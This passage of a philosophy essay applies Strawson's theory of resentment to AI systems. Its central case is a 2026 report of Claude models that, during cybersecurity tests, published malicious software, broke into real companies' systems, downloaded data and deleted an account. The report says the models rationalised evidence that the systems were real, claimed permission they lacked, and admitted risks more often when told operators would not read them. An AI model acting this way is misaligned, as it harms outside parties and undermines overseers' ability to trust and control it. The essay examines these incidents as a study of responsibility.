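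This is a useful way of finding out how far people can rely on a system, but a Strawsonian also needs to know the reasons behind its commitments. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster which would go to any lengths to toast bread is committed to toasting it, and that even a stream finding its way downhill might have a very weak commitment. He also says that a machine that recycled only to win people's trust and deceive them later would be committed to recycling. Whether people resent someone depends largely on that person's reasons, so they would feel quite differently about this machine and one that recycled because it cared about the damage waste does. A chatbot might be firmly committed to accurate medical advice only because accurate answers score well, in which case its commitment would show no regard for Owen.

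He considers the objection that a committed agent must also own up to its failures. He concedes that language models are bad at this. After a serious mistake they may reply "That's an excellent observation", as if the user were making a point in a discussion. Better meta-reflection would help a model recognise when it should apologise, though he admits this may not be enough.

### What tests of moral competence measure

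The evidence on moral reasoning is less informative than the number of studies suggests. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 studies of moral competence in language models, published between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested whether models reach particular verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a supposedly correct answer, although reasonable people often disagree about moral questions. Only 33 asked models to justify their answers, and only 28 checked whether a model's judgements were consistent.

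The studies provide even less evidence about the kind of mistake Owen's chatbot made. In nearly all of them, the scenario already identified what mattered morally. By Snoswell and colleagues' count, only one required a model to find the relevant details in a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information before judging. A model might answer "Should you recommend ibuprofen to a man on blood thinners?" very well and still fail to connect two remarks that Owen made an hour apart. Most of the studies also predate the models of late 2026, which may make this kind of mistake less often, but high scores on the same tests would not show that.

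Snoswell and colleagues also report that models understand moral concepts much better than they act on them. They see an opportunity for developers to use this understanding to train better behaviour. Someone who does not understand why an action is wrong may be exempt from blame, but someone who understands and does it anyway is the standard target of resentment. So if a model's understanding were real, failing to act on it would make the model easier to blame.

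However, they explain the gap by saying that language models are not "integrated individuals". When a man knows he should check a prescription but can't be bothered, the person who knows is also the person who fails to act. If a model's grasp of drug safety does not regularly influence the advice it gives, there may be no single agent that knew better. Owen would then be like someone who complains to one department of a badly run office about what another department did.

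For now, this supports at most limited membership in the moral community. Owen can sensibly ask his chatbot for reasons, dispute them and expect it to revise its advice, which are parts of answerability. The exchange does not show that he can hold it accountable, because it contains no evidence that his interests matter to the chatbot in their own right. Even the chatbot's answerability is incomplete if it gives way to unfounded complaints as readily as to justified ones.

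### Which objections would apply to any machine

Several of these failings come from particular designs. Developers can give a chatbot lasting memory, train it not to apologise for things it did not do, and connect its moral judgements more closely to its behaviour. At present a rebuke usually changes only the text a model is working from, not the model itself. Fleig-Goldstein notes that this would change if models could keep learning after release. A chatbot's moral development might then resemble a child's a little more, since people's complaints would help form its lasting dispositions.

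Keshet presents his argument as one about systems that predict and sample text, but part of it applies to other machines too. He relies on John Searle's claim that following formal rules for manipulating symbols is never enough for understanding. If Searle is right, no machine can understand a complaint merely by running a program, however it was trained. Keshet also borrows Stevan Harnad's argument that symbols get their meaning from contact with the world, which counts most heavily against models trained only on text. Keshet says that models that also process images and sound still rely mostly on text, but this is a fact about existing models, and a robot that had spent years handling objects would be in a different position.

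Roberts's appeal to the body is similar. A robot could have a body that it needed to protect and keep supplied with energy. If the body must be alive, the objection rules out every non-living machine, but it then needs an argument that being alive matters in itself. Macnamara's requirement that the wrongdoer be able to feel guilt would exclude any machine without feelings, unless a functional substitute for guilt is enough.

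Fenoglio makes an objection that no increase in ability could answer. He holds that to undertake a commitment is to occupy a position in a practice whose members can challenge one another, penalise one another and stop taking one another's word. When Owen uses a chatbot, he does all the assessing, and he or another human bears the consequences. Fenoglio thinks the same would be true of a far more capable model. He accepts the experiments on introspection, but says no evidence about a system's behaviour can show that it occupies such a position.

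He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines one. They might begin by giving a medical chatbot a licence that a regulator could take away, a public record of its mistakes, and a right to dispute complaints at a hearing. But these arrangements would not be enough to make it responsible, since a regulator can also withdraw approval from a faulty pacemaker, and an engineer could dispute complaints on its behalf. The chatbot would also have to understand the complaints and care about the people making them. If it did, there seems to be little reason for its responsibility to depend on having a licence. A community that denied it any position would then be making the same sort of mistake as one that refused to resent women.

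## The AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026

Owen's chatbot could only give him bad advice, and he took the ibuprofen himself. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, can do harm without anyone acting on what it says. Between July and September 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which versions of its model Claude broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. The models generally treated these systems as part of the exercise.

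### Four break-ins

All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Each model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access, and none of the instructions specified which systems were off limits. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of work, and no human stepped in.

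*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what each model did. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target and spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a replica and broke into a stranger's system, but stopped when it recognised a real company.

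Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times. It also entered another organisation's system and read someone's personal information.

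Anthropic changed its assessment of the first three incidents, which it had disclosed in July. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. In September Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively to justify what they were doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned tasks. Anthropic was judging its own product, and it arranged for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently.

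Applying Strawson's distinctions to Anthropic's findings is a philosophical interpretation that its investigators might not accept. Anthropic does not mention Strawson, and the investigators were not trying to find out whether Claude is morally responsible.

### "He didn't know"

Suppose a film company hires a stuntwoman to smash her way into a house and tells her it is a set. The company has sent her to the wrong address, and a family lives there. She does a lot of damage, but the family has little reason to resent her, because she thought nobody lived there. The models seem to have had the same excuse, since Anthropic had given them false information.

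Believing that a situation is simulated is a weaker excuse if the agent has explained away evidence that it is real, much as Mythos 5 did. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. When security companies' automatic scanners installed the software, it took the scanners for part of the exercise. Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps.

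Investigators also restarted the run from various points and changed what the model saw. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say so, but hardly changed what it did. It gave up its original plan only when it saw an explicit message that it had reached the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Ignorance is a poor excuse when someone avoided knowing a fact because it would have stopped them.

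The other models had different excuses. Opus 4.7 realised that the systems were real but assumed that their owners had agreed to what it was doing. It almost never asked whether anyone had given permission. When investigators asked if it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of their samples, but when they asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. This is a poor excuse, because anyone about to delete a stranger's account should first ask who authorised it.

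One might offer another of Strawson's pleas, "They left him no alternative", for the early version of Opus 4.6, because it had tried to stop and Anthropic's own software prevented it. The plea is not quite true, since the model could have stayed idle until the session ended. But its attempts to stop make the case look less serious, and Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than about the others.

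The research model has the best claim to be excused for ignorance, because it at least investigated. But when questioned, it admitted that it had read the evidence in a way that suited its task. When investigators changed the instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty, it always did so soon after losing its target, so it does not seem to have been looking for an opportunity to attack strangers.

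### What "reckless" implies

Anthropic's definition of recklessness describes a pattern of behaviour, a tendency to keep working when this could cause harm. A robot lawnmower that runs over someone's foot has that tendency too, but calling it reckless in this sense would not attribute to it any attitude towards that person. In criminal law, a person is usually reckless only if she is aware of a serious risk and unreasonably takes it. Recklessness of this kind does imply a quality of will, because it shows how little the danger to other people mattered to her.

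Some of the evidence suggests that Mythos 5 was reckless in this fuller sense. Investigators interrupted a copy of the run and asked how likely it was that the target was real, and the model put the chance at 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. In the cases where it had admitted that harm was possible, it backed away from the admission like this 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. A stuntwoman who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that a family is inside, and who lowers her estimate to one in fifty when someone objects, shows the family very little regard.

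However, the model's answers contradicted each other, so they cannot all have been honest reports of what it believed. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when investigators said that its operators would not read the answer. Anthropic looked for unspoken doubts in the model's internal activity and found weak signs of them, which it regards as inconclusive. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. If Mythos 5 had no beliefs, that would undermine both the accusation that it ignored a risk it was aware of and the defence that it was honestly mistaken.

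There is better evidence that other people's claims had some influence on the models' actions. In reruns, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company about 69% of the time. This fell to about 23% when a notice on the company's system said that access was not permitted, and in most of those cases the model only read data and changed nothing. It fell to zero when the operator forbade access. The model therefore gave some weight to permission. But it might obey a rule about permission without caring about the people the rule protects, and Strawson's theory is about that kind of care.

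The same question applies to praise for the research model. If the stuntwoman stopped when she noticed a family photograph, the family might be grateful to her, but nobody could find out how often she would stop again. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped its attack, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. Its good decision therefore looks largely like luck, although many people's best decisions might look the same if they could be repeated.

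### Whether the models needed an excuse

Only someone who would otherwise be open to resentment needs an excuse. If the models were exempt, the only reason to ask whether they had grounds for thinking the internet was simulated was to find out what had gone wrong. Altehenger and Menges ask whether it makes sense to extend blame to AI systems that are intentional agents in a minimal sense. A model that pursues an aim for thirty hours and keeps revising its plans is probably such an agent. But a dog that spends all afternoon trying to get into a rubbish bin may be one too, so a Strawsonian will want more than minimal agency.

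Strawson exempts people who live in a world of delusion, and a model that mistakes real companies for actors seems rather like one of them. But copies of the same model could read the evidence correctly, and Mythos 5 mostly changed course when someone told it plainly where it was. If it had an incapacity, it was limited and appeared during long tasks. This would fit well with Hieronymi's idea that an incapacity can affect some of a person's behaviour and not the rest.

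One experiment supports that interpretation. Investigators reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. If an adult lost track of such an instruction so quickly, people would suspect a problem with her attention before they called her callous.

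However, a simple failure of attention should produce mistakes in both directions, whereas the models' mistakes tended to favour carrying on, as one would expect if the wish to finish the task was distorting their judgement. Their training could also explain this pattern. Anthropic trains its models largely in simulated settings, where it is usually correct to conclude that nothing is real, so they may lean towards that conclusion whenever they are uncertain. A pilot who had only flown simulators might make the same mistake in a real aircraft without lacking concern for the passengers.

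The findings do not establish which explanation is right. They make it reasonable to criticise the models' reasoning, since the models could sometimes recognise the criticism as correct. But they do not show that the models cared, or could care, about the systems' owners, and without evidence of this there is little case for resentment.

### Repairing the model and answering for the harm

Anthropic's response to the incidents closely fits the objective attitude. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused some tests and training, isolated its test environments more securely, and built monitors that block a model's attempt to escape and alert a human. In the spring, before the incidents, it had already repaired many flawed training tasks that rewarded cheating, and it renewed that work afterwards. These are ways of managing and training something,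 and none required the model to accept that it had done wrong.

But people also take the objective attitude towards normal adults when it is useful for policy. If a hospital changes its procedures after a surgeon's mistake, that does not imply that the surgeon is exempt from blame. Anthropic's response therefore shows what the company found useful, but not whether reproach would also have been appropriate.

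One change has the form of a demand. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording described the model's situation and became false when someone made a mistake, while the new instruction applies whatever the situation is. This is not yet moral address, since people also give instructions to dogs, but it at least relies on the model to restrain itself.

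The investigators asked the models what they were doing, challenged the answers and sometimes obtained an admission. This also resembled a demand for reasons, but the investigators were trying to diagnose a fault, much as a neurologist does when questioning a patient. They treated the answers as data that might depend on how they had phrased the question, and nobody expected the models to make amends.

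Anthropic itself notified the affected organisations and offered those it could reach help in repairing the damage. In July it wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", in which people review a failure without looking for culprits. The words "as if" leave some room for others to share the responsibility, including the partner that built the tests, but hardly for the model if the review is blameless.

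Someone who wants to blame Anthropic can point to its choice between two trained versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained with early versions of exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic was unsure of the exercises' quality and suspected that they made the model lazy. It released the second version, trained without them, which its employees found much more usable, although it had done slightly worse in tests of its behaviour. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. The difference in the tests was within the normal range, so the choice was not obviously careless. But people made it, and they can explain it, regret it and change their policy, as Anthropic says it has.

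The participant stance would fit the model as well only if the model's admissions affected what it did next. When Mythos 5 admitted that its actions might harm someone, it would have to stop for that reason, without an engineer retraining it. It would also have to learn of the harm from the people who suffered it. *Find the Gap* argues that a victim's indignation can move a wrongdoer to take steps now, even if he could not have foreseen or prevented what he did. The security company's indignation could have moved Anthropic to take such steps, but it never reached the model.

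### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values, combines the two attitudes. Askell and Carlsmith write mainly for Claude and explain their reasons in the hope that it will agree. They want it to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", and they compare trusting its judgement to trusting an experienced professional. They also want humans to be able to correct or stop it even when it is confident that it is right. The parents in Strawson's example treat a child in both ways, though they expect to do less and less of the second.

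The constitution treats mistakes mainly as a reason for human oversight. Askell and Carlsmith say that current models may cause harm because of mistaken beliefs, flawed values or a limited understanding of their situation. Strawson would treat an honest mistake very differently from a flaw in someone's values. A company that only wants to prevent harm has less need for this distinction, because being able to stop the model helps in every case. Anthropic also promises in the constitution to be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, which makes the company answerable for Claude's mistakes whether or not Claude is answerable too.

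The standard may not fully apply to every model in the incidents. Askell and Carlsmith wrote it for Anthropic's generally available models, and say that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

### How victims make sense of what happened

After Mythos 5 entered the security company's database, an engineer there might at first resent an unknown criminal. In July she learns that the intruder was an AI model whose makers had misinformed it, and her resentment fades, as it would towards the stuntwoman. In September she reads that the model had explained away the evidence, and she is angry again. But she doesn't know whether it makes sense to be angry with a model.

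Rebera (2024), in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, argues that people make sense of harm partly by withdrawing or sustaining their resentment as they learn more about what someone did, why he did it and what sort of person he is. AI agents can disrupt this process. The victim may then suffer a second harm, which Rebera calls hermeneutic harm, whether or not there is a responsibility gap.

In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) define hermeneutic harm as the emotional and psychological pain of being unable, for a long time, to make sense of an event in one's life. It is a secondary harm, like the trauma left by a mugging. One of their examples comes from South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, where Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered under apartheid, said, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

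People can put some misfortunes down to bad luck and move on, but Rebera and colleagues say that people harmed by an agent need to understand its motives. The researchers do not consider AI systems full moral agents, but they think that some act independently enough to make victims look for motives. An explanation may not be enough. A pedestrian might understand that a self-driving car hit her to prevent a worse accident and still be unable to accept that a machine had weighed her life against other people's.

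The harm in the 2026 incidents was probably mild. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the software belonged to security companies, which install new software to examine it. But if a model had shut down a hospital's computers in the same way, a patient's family might have struggled for years with the engineer's question.

Rebera and colleagues explain why victims look for someone to resent, but they do not show that the machine is a suitable target. They say that when a person is making sense of an event, an account's truth matters less than its coherence and its fit with what the person already believes. A victim might therefore find peace by resenting a model that had no will, or by deciding that a model with a will was only a faulty tool. For Strawson, resenting a model that had no will would be inappropriate, however much it helped the victim. The engineer would do better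 to direct any remaining resentment at the people who left the connection open and chose which version of the model to release, because she can find out their motives.

### Which Claude to blame

Even if resentment of an AI could be appropriate, the engineer would need to know which AI to resent. She might blame the trained model, Mythos 5, which many people can run at once. She might instead blame the running copy that entered her company's database, or the whole agent, meaning that copy together with its instructions, tools and records.

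*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets Claude improve his slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and recruits models from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and the rest insist that they did what he allowed. The paper asks whether the Claudes are one agent, because they began as identical copies, or eighteen agents, because they have separate tasks and memories.

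Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification connects an AI's action to a human who can answer for it. In the 2026 incidents this was fairly easy once Anthropic looked, though two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. Thick identification sorts AIs into lasting agents with coherent goals of their own. Arbel and colleagues think the law will also need thick identification, because a penalty deters an AI only if it falls on the one that misbehaved.

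Whether Mythos 5 should have known better depends partly on whether the agent is the trained model or the single run. The accusation relies partly on other copies, which recognised the evidence as real when they saw it piece by piece. If the agent is the trained model, it had this ability and did not use it, but if the agent is the single run, its accusers are comparing it with other runs that had not spent hours on the task. Even the single run was not very unified. Its history grew so long that the software condensed it twice, and after the second time the model became much more likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems.

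Blaming the trained model would make most sense as a judgement of character. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, which suggests a stable disposition rather than one copy's lapse. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for two newer models. Anthropic warns that the test was designed to provoke such behaviour, and the models correctly believed the setting was simulated. But a copy can have a disposition without acting on it. Most copies of Mythos 5 never entered anyone's database, and it would be odd to resent a copy that was helping someone with a spreadsheet while another copy did.

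Blaming the running copy avoids this problem, but the copy stopped when its session timed out, long before anyone knew what it had done. Its successors can't easily confess on its behalf either. Anthropic gave newer models the record of the incidents as if they had done the work themselves, and asked whether the reasoning was biased. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 nearly always said that it was. They were right, but if this was a confession, it was to something another model had done.

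Arbel and colleagues propose creating identifiable agents by law. Humans would own an "algorithmic corporation", but AIs would run it, and it could own property, make contracts and defend itself in court. The AIs in charge would need its money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have reason to share control only with AIs with the same goals. Corporations that chose badly would tend to fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents that take care to avoid paying damages.

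This might work well to deter harm and compensate victims. The argument is meant to be purely pragmatic and not to depend on whether AIs are conscious. Strawson's optimists justified punishment in the same way, and he thought they left out reactive attitudes such as resentment. This argument leaves them out too. An algorithmic corporation could pay the security company for the break-in and remain as indifferent to the company's engineer as before. If an AI had lasting, coherent goals, she could at least try to discover its attitude to her, which she could not do with a copy that ran for less than two days.
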